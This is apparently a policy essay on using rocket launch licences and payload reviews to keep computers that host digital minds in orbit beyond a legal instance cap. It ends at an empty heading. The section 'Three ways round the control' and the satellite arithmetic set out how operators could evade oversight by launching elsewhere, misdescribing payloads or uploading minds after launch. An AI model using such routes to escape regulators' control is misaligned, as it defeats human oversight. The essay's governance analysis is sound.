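# Launch licensing as a control on computers that host digital minds in orbit

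## Digital minds, orbital data centres and the case for control at launch

A launch licence is a state's permission for a particular rocket launch or series of launches. Before granting one, the licensing authority normally checks what the rocket will carry, a step called payload review. Export controls separately require permission to send listed goods, software or technical data to another country or its nationals. Governments wrote these rules to protect people and property, guard military technology and meet their duties under the space treaties.

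The same rules might also help enforce a limit on the number of digital minds. A digital mind is a computer program, such as an emulation of a human brain or an advanced AI, that has or may have a mind of moral importance. If a government set an instance cap, a legal limit on how many copies of such minds may run at the same time, anyone who wanted to run more would have a reason to put the surplus hardware in orbit, where inspectors cannot go. Whether launch licences, payload reviews and export controls could keep that hardware on the ground depends partly on powers that states already hold and partly on powers they would have to create. No law caps digital minds today, and no regulator appears to have ruled on the matter.

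### Why a society might cap running minds

The worry behind a cap is that software can be copied quickly and cheaply. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that anyone with spare hardware can duplicate a program exactly and almost at once, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn back its cost. A population change that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. Each copy would probably also cost less to support than a person, because it would not need housing or medicine.

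That kind of growth would undermine both universal basic income and elections. If digital minds have as good a claim as people to a basic income, equal payments have to shrink until no human can live on them. If digital minds can vote, whoever can pay for the most copies wins the election. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would very likely restrict how fast anyone reproduced, perhaps by requiring a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota. An instance cap would limit copies of digital minds in much the same way as that quota.

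Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add a reason that concerns the minds themselves. Firms and states that create minds for profit or power may lack a parent's instincts, so regulation has to prevent them from creating minds whose lives would go badly. Bostrom and Shulman also hold, tentatively, that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, the morally important number is how many copies are running, and a stored file adds nothing to it, so the cap counts running copies.

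A cap on the number of digital minds is still a crude control. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, so a single legal instance might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. An owner could also stay under the cap while deleting and replacing minds every hour. Not everyone would want a cap, either. It restricts reproduction in a way that most people would find intolerable if a state did it to them, and on moral views that value creating good lives, preventing those lives is a loss. Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to exist and to thrive. The case for launch control takes the cap as given and concerns only its enforcement.

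Bostrom and Shulman argue that public oversight must reach inside every machine that could run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. This category, mind-hosting compute, includes all capable hardware, whatever its owner declared it to be for. On Earth, a state can send inspectors into a building, cut off the electricity or seize the racks. A satellite runs on solar power, and inspectors cannot visit it. Vishal Sharma, a specialist in data privacy and cyber law, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that no existing means of inspection or seizure works once computation has left the atmosphere, and he describes processors in orbit as beyond the reach of any subpoena. The second claim goes too far, since the company, its staff, its ground stations and most of its customers remain on some state's territory, where courts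 can reach them. But he is right about the hardware, which officials cannot physically reach.

How much orbital hosting matters to a cap on digital minds depends on why the legislature wanted the cap. A state can refuse votes and benefits to copies in orbit as easily as to copies on Earth, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies in roughly this way. But refusing votes and benefits doesn't help a mind that is suffering in orbit, so orbital hosting most directly undermines a cap meant to protect the welfare of the minds themselves.

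### Orbital computing in 2026

An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites whose main job is computing. Those in orbit so far are small. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an engineering and cost assessment by the research group Forethought, describes Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite launched in 2025 with an Nvidia H100, a processor used in AI data centres on the ground. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve working satellites and has run Qwen3, a large language model from Alibaba. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips, and it has since flown a test satellite.

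In early 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, the US radio regulator, for permission to launch and operate up to one million data-centre satellites. The commission approved the constellation, now named Starmind, in November 2026, and SpaceX intends to launch the first satellites in the third quarter of 2027. Blue Origin and several startups have similar plans, and Nvidia has announced a processor module made for space.

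Whether orbital computing grows to a serious size depends mostly on the price of launch. Forethought puts today's price at about $1,500 per kilogram and estimates that an orbital data centre would match the cost of one on the ground at about $100 per kilogram. In its model, a gigawatt of orbital computing costs $35.0 billion over five years at $100 per kilogram, against $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion for a ground site that generates its own power. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital figure rises to $48.2 billion. Reaching $100 requires SpaceX to fly each stage of its Starship rocket about ten times. When Forethought published its assessment in May 2026, SpaceX had reflown a booster but had never recovered the upper stage for a second flight.

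Forethought concludes that orbit will probably hold no meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could credibly take much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, about four gigawatts are launched during 2031, when the ground has perhaps a hundred. In its fast scenario, up to a hundred gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought admits that it has few good reference points for either scenario. Its estimate also assumes that no transformative AI arrives first. If digital minds are numerous enough that a legislature wants an instance cap, transformative AI may well have arrived already, in which case the forecast does not apply.

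Of the engineering limits that Forethought describes, chip failure would help a regulator enforce an instance cap more than low bandwidth between satellites would. Links between satellites carry far too little data for training frontier models, which requires thousands of processors to exchange results at every step, but they are good enough for inference, the running of an already trained model. Someone evading an instance cap wants to run copies, so the bandwidth limit gives the cap little protection, at least where each copy fits on one satellite or a few. Forethought also assumes that about 9% of processors fail each year and that nobody can replace them, which leaves an orbital data centre with about 62% of its original capacity after five years. An illegal population of minds in orbit would therefore have to shrink unless its owner kept launching new hardware, which would mean going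 through launch licensing again each time.

### What makes a chokepoint

The idea of stopping the hardware at launch assumes that launch is a chokepoint, a step that every supplier must pass through and that a few actors can close. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the standard account of how states come to control such steps. Businesses looking for efficiency build networks in which most traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

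Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access had no comparable way to deal with the others. The United States and its European allies could shut an adversary out of SWIFT as long as they agreed to. The US government could collect information from the American hubs that carry much of the internet's traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make those hubs exclude other countries. Farrell and Newman derive their conditions from these cases. The hubs must be few, and the state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over them, along with suitable laws and agencies. States that share control must act together.

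Launch fits this account only in part. Rockets and launch sites are few, and states have jurisdiction over them. But banks joined SWIFT largely because other banks had, which made it very hard to leave. A satellite owner gains nothing from flying on the most popular rocket except perhaps a lower price, so a rival launcher has less to overcome. Farrell and Newman exempt markets that have many suppliers and need no shared network. A state that closes a chokepoint also gives everyone outside it a reason to build an alternative. Farrell and Newman recall that Germany set about developing wireless when Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables before the First World War.

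Forethought expects the only near-term route to large-scale orbital computing to be through SpaceX, which has also operated a frontier AI laboratory since it acquired the AI company xAI. A government that wanted to block launches of these computers would therefore be relying on a company with a strong commercial interest in launching them.

### Who answers for a satellite

States license launches in part because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes them internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private firms. It requires that private activities have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, much as a ship stays under the law of its flag state.

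Under the treaty rules on liability and registration, a launching State is one that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. One satellite can have several launching States. All are potentially liable for damage it causes, but only one registers it. Article VI assigns supervision to the "appropriate" state and does not define that word, though Sharma writes as if it meant the launching State.

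Suppose a company in Luxembourg buys a flight from Florida. The United States is a launching State because the rocket leaves from its territory. Luxembourg may be one too, if it counts as having procured the launch, and if it registers the satellite, it has jurisdiction over it in orbit. The United States would still share the liability, but its best opportunity to object would have passed at lift-off. Launch is therefore an appealing point of control, because the hardware is briefly within the borders of the state it launches from, even if another state will be responsible for it later.

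Neither Article mentions computing or obliges a state to refuse a payload because it might host digital minds. But under them, every private satellite should have a government's permission.

### The argument in six premises

The case for control at launch comes down to these claims:

1. Dependence: all orbital compute must leave from Earth on a rocket.
2. Concentration: few actors can launch it.
3. Authority: those actors, or the states that license them, may lawfully refuse to launch it on the ground that it could host digital minds.
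4. Recognition: they can tell which payloads to refuse.
5. Coordination: no other launching State accepts what one has refused.
6. Durability: whatever goes up stays within the terms of its licence.

If all six conditions hold, the states that license launches can keep the surplus minds out of orbit. Concentration, authority and coordination correspond to Farrell and Newman's conditions for a chokepoint. The other three arise because the regulator has to use a physical control to stop something that is partly software.

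Dependence looks the firmest of them, because nobody makes processors in space, but it would fail if somebody learned to. *Space governance*, a profile of the field by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses probes that could build settlements from stored blueprints, replicate themselves and carry digital human minds. The profile describes this as very speculative, and dependence seems safe for the coming decades. But it applies only to hardware, and a digital mind can be sent to orbit by radio without any launch authority seeing it.

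The distinction between existing and new powers matters most for a regulator's authority to refuse a launch. A regulator with a general power to refuse dangerous payloads may still have no power to refuse one because it would host digital minds. Such payloads are also difficult to recognise, because the processors that could run a digital mind are also used to process satellite images and answer customers' questions.

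How reliably the six premises must hold depends on the purpose of the cap. If a legislature regards even one abused mind in orbit as intolerable, all six must hold almost without exception. If it mainly wants to prevent a population of billions, it can tolerate some minds above the cap, provided that launch control keeps the excess small or makes it expensive.

The argument is reconstructed from claims that several authors make separately and for their own purposes. Bostrom and Shulman come closest to making it. They say that society must be able to govern any hardware that can house digital minds, that it must regulate AI reproduction, and that states should supplement the Outer Space Treaty. However, they raise the treaty because they are concerned about conflict over resources in space and unsafe AI development in pursuit of them, and they do not connect it to counting minds. Forethought's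 *How to Make the Future Better* includes the number of objects sent into orbit among the things that a treaty, or the leading countries on their own, might restrict. It suggests that such limits could take effect only once some condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. The aim is to stop one country or company from seizing so much of the solar system that it dominates the rest. Sharma claims that hardware in orbit escapes inspection, and he proposes building a monitoring program into the satellite. A state could make this a condition of launch, though he does not propose that himself.

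### Three ways round the control

An operator who wants to run surplus minds in orbit could launch elsewhere, misdescribe the payload or repurpose it later. Each tactic calls for a different countermeasure, so a state that has dealt with one may not have dealt with the others.

Launching elsewhere means using a rocket that no cap-enforcing state licensed. This is possible if either concentration or coordination fails. It need not involve deception, because the state that licenses the flight may have no cap and no objection. A cap-enforcing state can still act against its own nationals and companies if they take part, and it can restrict exports of the chips and the satellite. If both the operator and the hardware are foreign, it can do little beyond diplomacy.

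Misdescription means presenting computers that host digital minds as something else, such as a communications relay or a processor for Earth images, to obtain a licence from a state that enforces a cap. It works if the regulator doesn't recognise what the computers are for. Because someone has made a false statement to a regulator before launch, the state has a conventional offence to investigate and people on the ground to prosecute, but discovering the deception after lift-off does not bring the satellite back.

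Repurposing is the hardest of the three to prevent at launch, because there may be nothing wrong at that point. An operator could declare a data centre for commercial inference, receive a licence for that use, and load digital minds onto it two years later. Every statement in the application was true, so only durability fails. Forethought suggests that companies might protect AI models from theft by launching satellites "empty" and sending up the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, over an encrypted link once the hardware is in orbit. The same practice would make repurposing easy, since even a thorough payload review would find only processors and memory.

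## How many routes to orbit there are, and how little has to slip through

Concentration, the premise that few actors can launch the hardware, is the easiest of the six premises to check against figures. It holds well for the huge data centres that companies hope to fly in the 2030s, which only one rocket could carry at a tolerable price. It is much weaker for a small illegal population of digital minds. Under mid-range assumptions, ten satellites could host 10,000 of them, and several countries could launch ten satellites within a few months.

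### Launches and mass to orbit

BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, an annual count by a space consultancy, lists 325 orbital launches in 2025, including failures. American companies made 193 of them, Chinese organisations 93, Russia 17 and the rest of the world 22. SpaceX alone made 165, more than all non-American organisations combined.

Mass matters more than the number of flights for a control on hardware, and SpaceX's lead is even larger by mass. It carried about 2,225 of the 2,712 tonnes of spacecraft launched in 2025, or 82%. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation came second with about 262 tonnes. The half-year figures below are sums from two quarterly BryceTech briefings, *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* and, for the second quarter, *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026).

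| BryceTech's figures | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches, worldwide | 325 | 153 |
| by US companies | 193 | 94 |
| by Chinese organisations | 93 | 44 |
| Mass to orbit, worldwide | 2,712 t | 1,380 t |
| on SpaceX rockets | 2,225 t (82%) | 1,047 t (76%) |

SpaceX's share of the mass launched fell from 86% in the first quarter of 2026 to 67% in the second. Two quarters are too few to show that its dominance is ending.

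The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps a separate record, *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, which lists 329 launch attempts in 2025, 181 of them American. The difference from BryceTech's 193 seems to come mostly from Rocket Lab, which has its headquarters in the United States and a subsidiary in New Zealand. BryceTech counts it as American. McDowell includes the Starship test flights, which bring SpaceX to 170 attempts in Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, a breakdown based on his data.

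Estimates of mass vary more, partly because some owners never publish their satellites' masses. Jonathan's Space Pages put the world total for 2025 at 3,194 tonnes, of which 2,712 were American. BryceTech's figure for the whole world is the same as this American figure by coincidence. Aviation Week, reporting an analysis by McDowell, gives 2,921 tons for the United States, 338 for China and 67 for Russia. McDowell's total for 2026 was 2,121 tonnes by late September: 1,811 American, 214.5 Chinese, 59 Russian, 17 European and 19 from all others. His figures appear to go by the satellite's nationality, while BryceTech's go by the rocket's, but the American share is above four-fifths on either basis.

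### States that can launch and companies that sell launches

Launch capability looks least concentrated when counted by state. BryceTech's list for 2025 has launch organisations from the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Iran, Israel and South Korea, along with Europe's Arianespace, and it omits any state that had the means but did not fly that year. More may join, as *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025), a survey of companies building small rockets, notes that Isar Aerospace in Europe and Gilmour Space in Australia both attempted orbital launches in 2025. A government trying to close every route would therefore have to deal with about ten others, and the United States, China, Russia and Iran agree on very little.

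There are more launch organisations than launching states, but an outsider could hire only some of them. BryceTech's *Q1 2026 Global Space Activity* (2026) counts 25 providers that flew in 2025, 13 of which flew again in the first quarter of 2026. Nine of the 25 are Chinese and six are American. The list also includes the Iranian Space Agency, the China Manned Space Agency and the Israel Defense Forces. A private group could not buy a flight for its satellite of processors from an army, but a group with a government behind it might get one, so these organisations matter if the evader is a state or has a state's protection.

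Commercial customers can have very few launch providers to choose from. Amazon had booked 24 flights on Blue Origin's New Glenn for its internet satellites, according to Exame's *Blue Origin adia New Glenn para 2027* (2026), but it has also had to buy launches from United Launch Alliance and from SpaceX, its direct competitor in satellite internet. A company that needs thousands of satellites in orbit on schedule goes to whoever has rockets to spare, while someone with ten satellites can wait for a slot or pay extra for one.

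### Starship and its rivals

Only one rocket, SpaceX's Starship, is suitable for launching data centres at scale, and it is unfinished. Forethought's cost assessment compares Starship, which should lift 150 to 200 tonnes to low orbit, with its two closest competitors. Blue Origin's New Glenn lifts 45 tonnes. The company has announced a larger version, perhaps ready in 2027, that would lift more than 70 tonnes, but in 2025 it shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. China's Long March 9 should lift 150 tonnes, but Forethought does not expect it to fly until between 2030 and 2033. The European, Japanese and Indian space agencies are not developing anything comparable. Forethought estimates that the competitors are three to five years behind.

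Reuse matters more than size, because the price of a launch depends mainly on how many flights share the cost of building the rocket. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX throws it away after one flight, launch costs about $475 per kilogram. Flying the booster, the lower stage, ten times brings that down to about $228. Flying both stages ten times brings it to about $93, just below the $100 break-even price, and flying both 25 times brings it to about $51. On these estimates, a company that recovers only its boosters, as Blue Origin now intends, would stay well above $100.

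Starship has made progress since Forethought published those numbers in May 2026. It first reached orbit on 28 September, on its fourteenth test flight, and did so again on 13 November, releasing 26 of SpaceX's new Starlink internet satellites each time, according to Space.com's *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. On 14 November the launch tower in Texas caught the returning upper stage in its mechanical arms for the first time. SpaceX had called off the booster's catch and sent it out over the Gulf, where it exploded just before hitting the water, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). As of that flight, SpaceX had caught three boosters of an older version and reflown two of them, but it had not recovered a booster of the current version or reflown an upper stage.

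Forethought's $93 figure therefore still depends on something SpaceX has not done once, let alone ten times. Infobae's *Starship llegó a órbita y soltó 26 satélites Starlink* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Musk expects to launch a Starship every week in the first half of 2027. His schedules have usually slipped, so Forethought adds a year or two to his forecasts.

SpaceX's competitors fell further behind in the same months. A New Glenn exploded on its pad in Florida in May 2026, and Blue Origin does not expect the next launch before January 2027, according to Engadget's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026). The company had planned twelve flights for 2026. Rocket Lab's medium-sized Neutron, originally due to launch in 2024, may not fly until 2027 either, The Space Review (2026) reports. Anyone who wants to put gigawatts of computing in orbit before about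 2030 will almost certainly depend on a single company, SpaceX.

### When the launch company owns the computers

SpaceX is also building the computers. Its *Starmind* page describes a factory in Bastrop, Texas, to produce thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027, and a chip plant called Terafab that the company plans to run with Tesla. The satellites can use processors from any supplier, and SpaceX has turned to Nvidia for some of them, according to Techstrong.it. Results come back to Earth through SpaceX's Starlink network. Since SpaceX also owns xAI, a single company could train the program, build the computer it runs on, launch that computer and carry its messages.

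On most commercial flights, the launch company carries somebody else's satellite and has its own reasons to ask what is inside, since it could lose a rocket or a licence if the payload is dangerous or illegal. That check disappears when SpaceX launches its own satellites, because there's no second company to ask. The regulator is then the only outsider to examine the payload, and it has to rely largely on what SpaceX tells it.

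It also divides SpaceX's interests. In Farrell and Newman's example, SWIFT could cut off a bank and lose little more than that bank's fees. SpaceX would also lose little by refusing to launch a rival's computers, and might even gain from it, but refusing to launch its own would mean giving up a business it has promised to investors. If a government left the screening to SpaceX, the company would probably be stricter with competitors than with Starmind. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) warns that AI companies could come to depend on SpaceX for computing in orbit, as its rivals in satellite internet already depend on its rockets. Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX, and Google has been in talks. Enforcing an instance cap through launch would give SpaceX another way to decide which companies can compete.

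Integration makes monitoring easier for a regulator, because a large part of the world's orbital computing may come from one American company with a known factory. Inspectors could count the satellites in Bastrop long before any reached a launch pad. Fifty satellite builders and ten launch companies would be much harder to watch. But a government might be reluctant to confront the company, because grounding Starship to enforce a cap would also stop every other payload that only Starship can lift.

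A legislature could require SpaceX to separate the two businesses, so that the launcher would again be examining someone else's satellites. Separation would probably raise the cost of computing in orbit. Andrew McCalip, an engineer whose cost model appears in the University of Virginia study *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (NSDPI, 2026), argues that only SpaceX could bring costs low enough and that vertical integration is "the whole ballgame". Higher costs would not be a serious drawback for a government that wants fewer unlicensed minds in orbit.

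### How many minds fit on one satellite

Whether a tight market is enough depends on how much hardware an evader needs. Suppose a government caps digital minds at one million and is willing to tolerate an excess of 1%, or 10,000 minds. The number of satellites that would use up this tolerance follows from the computing power of one satellite and the computing power that one mind requires:

satellites = tolerated minds × operations per second per mind ÷ operations per second per satellite

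SpaceX has published a design called AI1 for the first Starmind satellites. It is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its panels open, and supplies its processors with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The radio regulator's approval in November 2026 describes a similar craft, 70 to 75 metres across, with 110 square metres of radiators and solar panels generating up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Some of the extra power may go to equipment other than the processors, or the design may have grown.

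SpaceX does not say how many operations per second AI1 will perform. Musk has compared its load to a single Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of AI processors that draws around 140 kilowatts on the ground, according to Tom's Hardware. A rack of that generation peaks at roughly 10¹⁸ operations per second with 4-bit numbers, a very coarse format that often suffices for running AI models, and at about a sixth of that with 16-bit numbers. The calculation below uses the 4-bit figure, which favors the evader.

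The satellite's mass is also uncertain. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per tonne, which would make a 150-kilowatt satellite weigh about 2.1 tonnes. By the figures in the NSDPI study, the Starlink satellites SpaceX has mass-produced so far generate 37 kilowatts per tonne, which would put the same satellite at about 4 tonnes. Nobody outside the company can check the 2.1-tonne figure until one flies.

The usual reference for how much computing power a mind needs is a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. His range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he leaves some chance that the true figure is far above that range.

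| Operations per second for one mind | Minds per satellite | Satellites for 10,000 minds | Mass at 2.1 t each | Mass at 4 t each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 t | 0.4 t |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10 | 21 t | 40 t |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 | 1,000 | 2,100 t | 4,000 t |

Carlsmith's range covers a factor of ten thousand, and the answer varies by the same factor. No other input matters nearly as much. Doubling the satellite's mass, or doubling the cap while keeping the 1% tolerance, changes the answer by a factor of two.

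### What the calculation leaves out

Memory could change the result more than anything else the calculation leaves out. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, which gives each of 1,000 minds only 20 gigabytes. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so an emulation that stored just one byte for each would need 100 terabytes. One such mind would need five satellites, and 10,000 minds would need 50,000 satellites. The links between satellites would probably also be too slow for a mind spread over five of them to run at normal speed.

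Copies of one program avoid most of this problem as long as they stay alike. The satellite can store what they share only once, just as an AI company serves many users at once from a single set of model weights, and each copy then needs extra memory only for what is unique to it. A thousand near-identical workers might fit where a single emulated person would not. As the copies learn and diverge, each needs more memory. So the central case in the table describes mass-produced minds much better than it describes a community of distinct individuals.

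The number of minds a satellite can host also depends on how fast they run. Carlsmith's figure is for a mind running at human speed. If the operator slows every mind to a tenth of that speed, a satellite whose processors could run 1,000 minds can run 10,000, if it has enough memory. It still produces the same amount of experience, about 1,000 mind-years per calendar year. A regulator worried about welfare might therefore do better to cap total experience rather than the number of copies, though experience would be harder to measure.

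Some of the table's omissions make evasion look easier than it would be. Processors rarely work at their peak, AI1's average power is a fifth below its maximum, and nobody has shown that 4-bit numbers are precise enough for a brain emulation. With 16-bit numbers, the central case would need about 60 satellites. Chips also fail in orbit, so the operator would have to launch spares. However, Forethought expects new processors to deliver five to ten times the performance per watt every few years. If that continued for a decade, the number of satellites needed in the bottom row could drop from 1,000 to 100 or fewer.

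The sum also doesn't show whether a program that uses 10¹⁵ operations a second would be a mind. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work, and a machine might do that work without feeling anything. Minds that resemble language models could need much more or much less of it, and it isn't obvious how to count them. A model holding a thousand conversations at once might be one instance or a thousand. Until the law settles how to count them, an inspector could know everything about the hardware and still not know how many minds the satellite held.

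### How tight the control would have to be

If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the control can let through at most ten satellites operating at once. Forethought expects an orbital data centre to last about five years, so an evader would have to replace two satellites a year to keep ten running. If the regulator misses more than two a year, the number running will eventually exceed ten.

SpaceX's position as the only cheap heavy launcher gives it little control over an evader who needs only ten satellites. Ten satellites weigh 21 to 40 tonnes, which is less than a third of one Starship load and about 8% to 15% of the mass that China's main launch company put into orbit in 2025. Russian satellites launched in 2026 totalled 59 tonnes by late September. Either country could add ten such satellites to its ordinary launch programme over a few flights if it had a reason to.

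Price would not stop the evader either. At today's $1,500 per kilogram, launching 21 tonnes costs about $32 million. Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware comes to $3.8 million per satellite, or $38 million for ten. The satellites' bodies, panels and radiators would add to that, but a rich individual or a government could still afford the total. A company competing with data centres on the ground has to wait for launch prices to fall to $100 per kilogram, but someone who wants to run minds that are illegal on the ground has no such competition and can pay the current price.

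The ten satellites might also be part of a lawful fleet. If SpaceX built all one million Starmind satellites it has permission for, and all of them matched AI1, the tolerance would be one satellite in 100,000. In a fleet of 5,000, it would be one in 500. An operator could repurpose ten satellites after launch even if the launch authorities had missed nothing. The whole constellation could run about a billion minds in the central case, a thousand times the cap.

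A government that believed the 10¹³ estimate should not rely on launch control to hold the excess to 1%. At that estimate, a tenth of one satellite, drawing about 15 kilowatts, would use up the tolerance. NSDPI puts a current Starlink satellite at 27 kilowatts, so a communications satellite of that size could run about 9,000 minds if half its power were diverted to processors. To prevent that, a regulator would have to look inside every large satellite that any country launches and be right almost every time.

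At 10¹⁷, the control can be fairly loose. The evader needs 1,000 satellites weighing 2,100 to 4,000 tonnes in total, or about 80% to 150% of the mass the world launched in 2025. In Forethought's slow scenario for the growth of orbital computing, each Starship carries about 3.7 megawatts, or some 24 satellites like AI1, so the fleet would need roughly 40 flights. Processors and launches would cost about $7 billion at today's prices. Nobody could launch this fleet unnoticed, and doing so before 2030 would be very hard without Starship, but the satellites could pass as an ordinary data-centre fleet.

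Scale matters in the same way if the legislature mainly fears a population of billions. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for each mind, a billion minds need a million satellites weighing at least 2.1 million tonnes. The world's rockets would take nearly 800 years to lift them at the 2025 rate. If SpaceX achieved its ambition of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year, a single year's launches could host about 670 million minds, but that would require about 10,000 Starship flights a year, and US site approvals currently allow 145. Control over one company's rocket would therefore be very useful against a population of that size.

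### Whether small rockets matter

New launching countries usually begin with small rockets, so a coalition that controlled every large rocket would still have to decide whether to worry about small ones. Rocket Lab's Electron can lift roughly 300 kilograms. If a satellite of that mass matched the power-to-mass ratio that SpaceX claims for AI1, one flight would carry about 21 kilowatts of computing. This estimate is optimistic, because basic equipment takes up a larger share of a small satellite's mass.

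If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, each small-rocket flight would add about 140 minds, and using up the tolerance would take 71 flights. The whole world made 325 launches in 2025. An evader with any access to a medium-sized rocket would have no reason to use small ones. At 10¹⁷, a small rocket carries one mind with a little room left over, so small rockets don't matter. They are dangerous only at 10¹³, where one launch could carry about 14,000 minds and exceed the tolerance by itself.

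Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100, is a less speculative comparison because it has flown. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, enough for one mind on Carlsmith's central estimate. An evader would need 10,000 such satellites to use up the tolerance, or 100 if a mind needs only 10¹³ operations a second.

Small-rocket companies are also struggling. Kulu finds that many have announced larger vehicles, while others have gone dormant. The larger vehicles should worry a regulator more, because a rocket that can lift ten tonnes could carry four AI1 satellites at SpaceX's claimed weight, so three flights would be enough for the central case.

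## What the US launch licence can refuse

Most of the mass that reaches orbit flies on American rockets, so the authority premise, that regulators may lawfully refuse hardware because it could host digital minds, matters most in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, licenses US commercial launches. It could probably refuse some orbital data centres today if the Defense Department or the State Department objected. But it has no clear power to refuse one because the minds aboard would suffer or would exceed an instance cap. Congress could grant that power in a few sentences, as it did in 2000 when it barred launch licences for advertising visible from the ground.

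### Who needs a licence

Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries*, anyone who launches a rocket from the United States needs a licence. American citizens, and companies organised under American law, need one wherever they launch. Rocket Lab, for example, holds an FAA licence for its Electron rocket, which flies mostly from New Zealand.

The rules are looser for a foreign company that Americans control. If it launches from another country's territory, it needs an American licence only where the two governments have agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. An American group that wanted to avoid the FAA could therefore set up a subsidiary in a willing country and launch from there. It could also buy a flight on a foreign rocket, because the licence requirement applies to whoever conducts the launch, not to the satellite's owner.

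One licence can cover many flights. Part 450, the rulebook that now governs all launch licensing, allows a single licence to cover several versions of a rocket, several kinds of mission and more than one launch site, according to an FAA press release (2026). The FAA issued only 14 of these licences in the rulebook's first five years. A regulator enforcing an instance cap would therefore rarely decide on a whole licence. It would mostly review payloads, since the FAA checks each one before it flies.

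### The policy review and the payload review

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the approvals an applicant needs. The FAA carries out policy, payload, safety and environmental reviews, in that order.

The policy review deals mainly with the rocket. The applicant describes the rocket's stages, propellants and flight path, and names any foreign owner of at least 10% of the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy review and approval*, the FAA must approve unless the launch would jeopardise US national security, foreign policy interests or international obligations. In this review, the FAA would see little difference between a payload of processors and a payload of cameras.

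The FAA would consider the computers in its payload review. The eCFR's *Payload review and determination* sets two conditions for approval. The applicant, or the payload's owner or operator, must hold every other licence the payload needs, and the launch must not jeopardise public health and safety, the safety of property, national security, foreign policy interests or international obligations. The FAA must be satisfied that there is no such danger before it approves a payload, whereas it can refuse policy approval only if it finds one. This makes it slightly easier for the FAA to act on doubts in the payload review, although it must give written reasons for refusing either approval.

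The applicant must state the payload's function, size, weight, composition, owner and operator, and any hazardous, radioactive or explosive contents. The applicant must also give the payload's orbits, the operations planned for its lifetime and any encryption of stored data or transmissions. The FAA's *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* (2024) also requires a complete manifest that includes hosted payloads, which are items that ride on a satellite or rocket and may belong to someone else.

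An honest applicant would therefore have to reveal racks of processors, but the list has no entry for processing speed, memory or the programs that will run. The FAA may ask for any other information it needs to judge the five protected interests, so it could easily justify asking about processing power if the Defense Department were worried about it. It would struggle to justify asking how many digital minds the satellite will host, because none of the five interests clearly depends on the answer.

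The question about encryption would not help much either. According to FAA guidance (2023), agencies ask it to learn whether hackers could take over the satellite, and an operator that uses a standard 256-bit cipher need only say so. Encryption that keeps hackers out also prevents inspectors from seeing what is running.

The FAA's guidance names ten agencies that it generally consults. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence advise on national security, and the State Department advises on foreign policy and treaties. NASA looks after its own missions. Three of the others deal with nuclear material, and the rest with radio, satellite cameras and shipping. None of the ten is responsible for judging whether a computer program might have a mind. The FAA may consult other agencies, but the final decision belongs to the Secretary of Transportation, whose powers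 the FAA exercises.

According to the same guidance, the criteria for both reviews "are not detailed". Vague criteria leave room for an agency to object to something new, but they also make a refusal easier to challenge. The owner of a refused payload is entitled to a hearing and can then go to court.

### Whether the grounds for refusal cover digital minds

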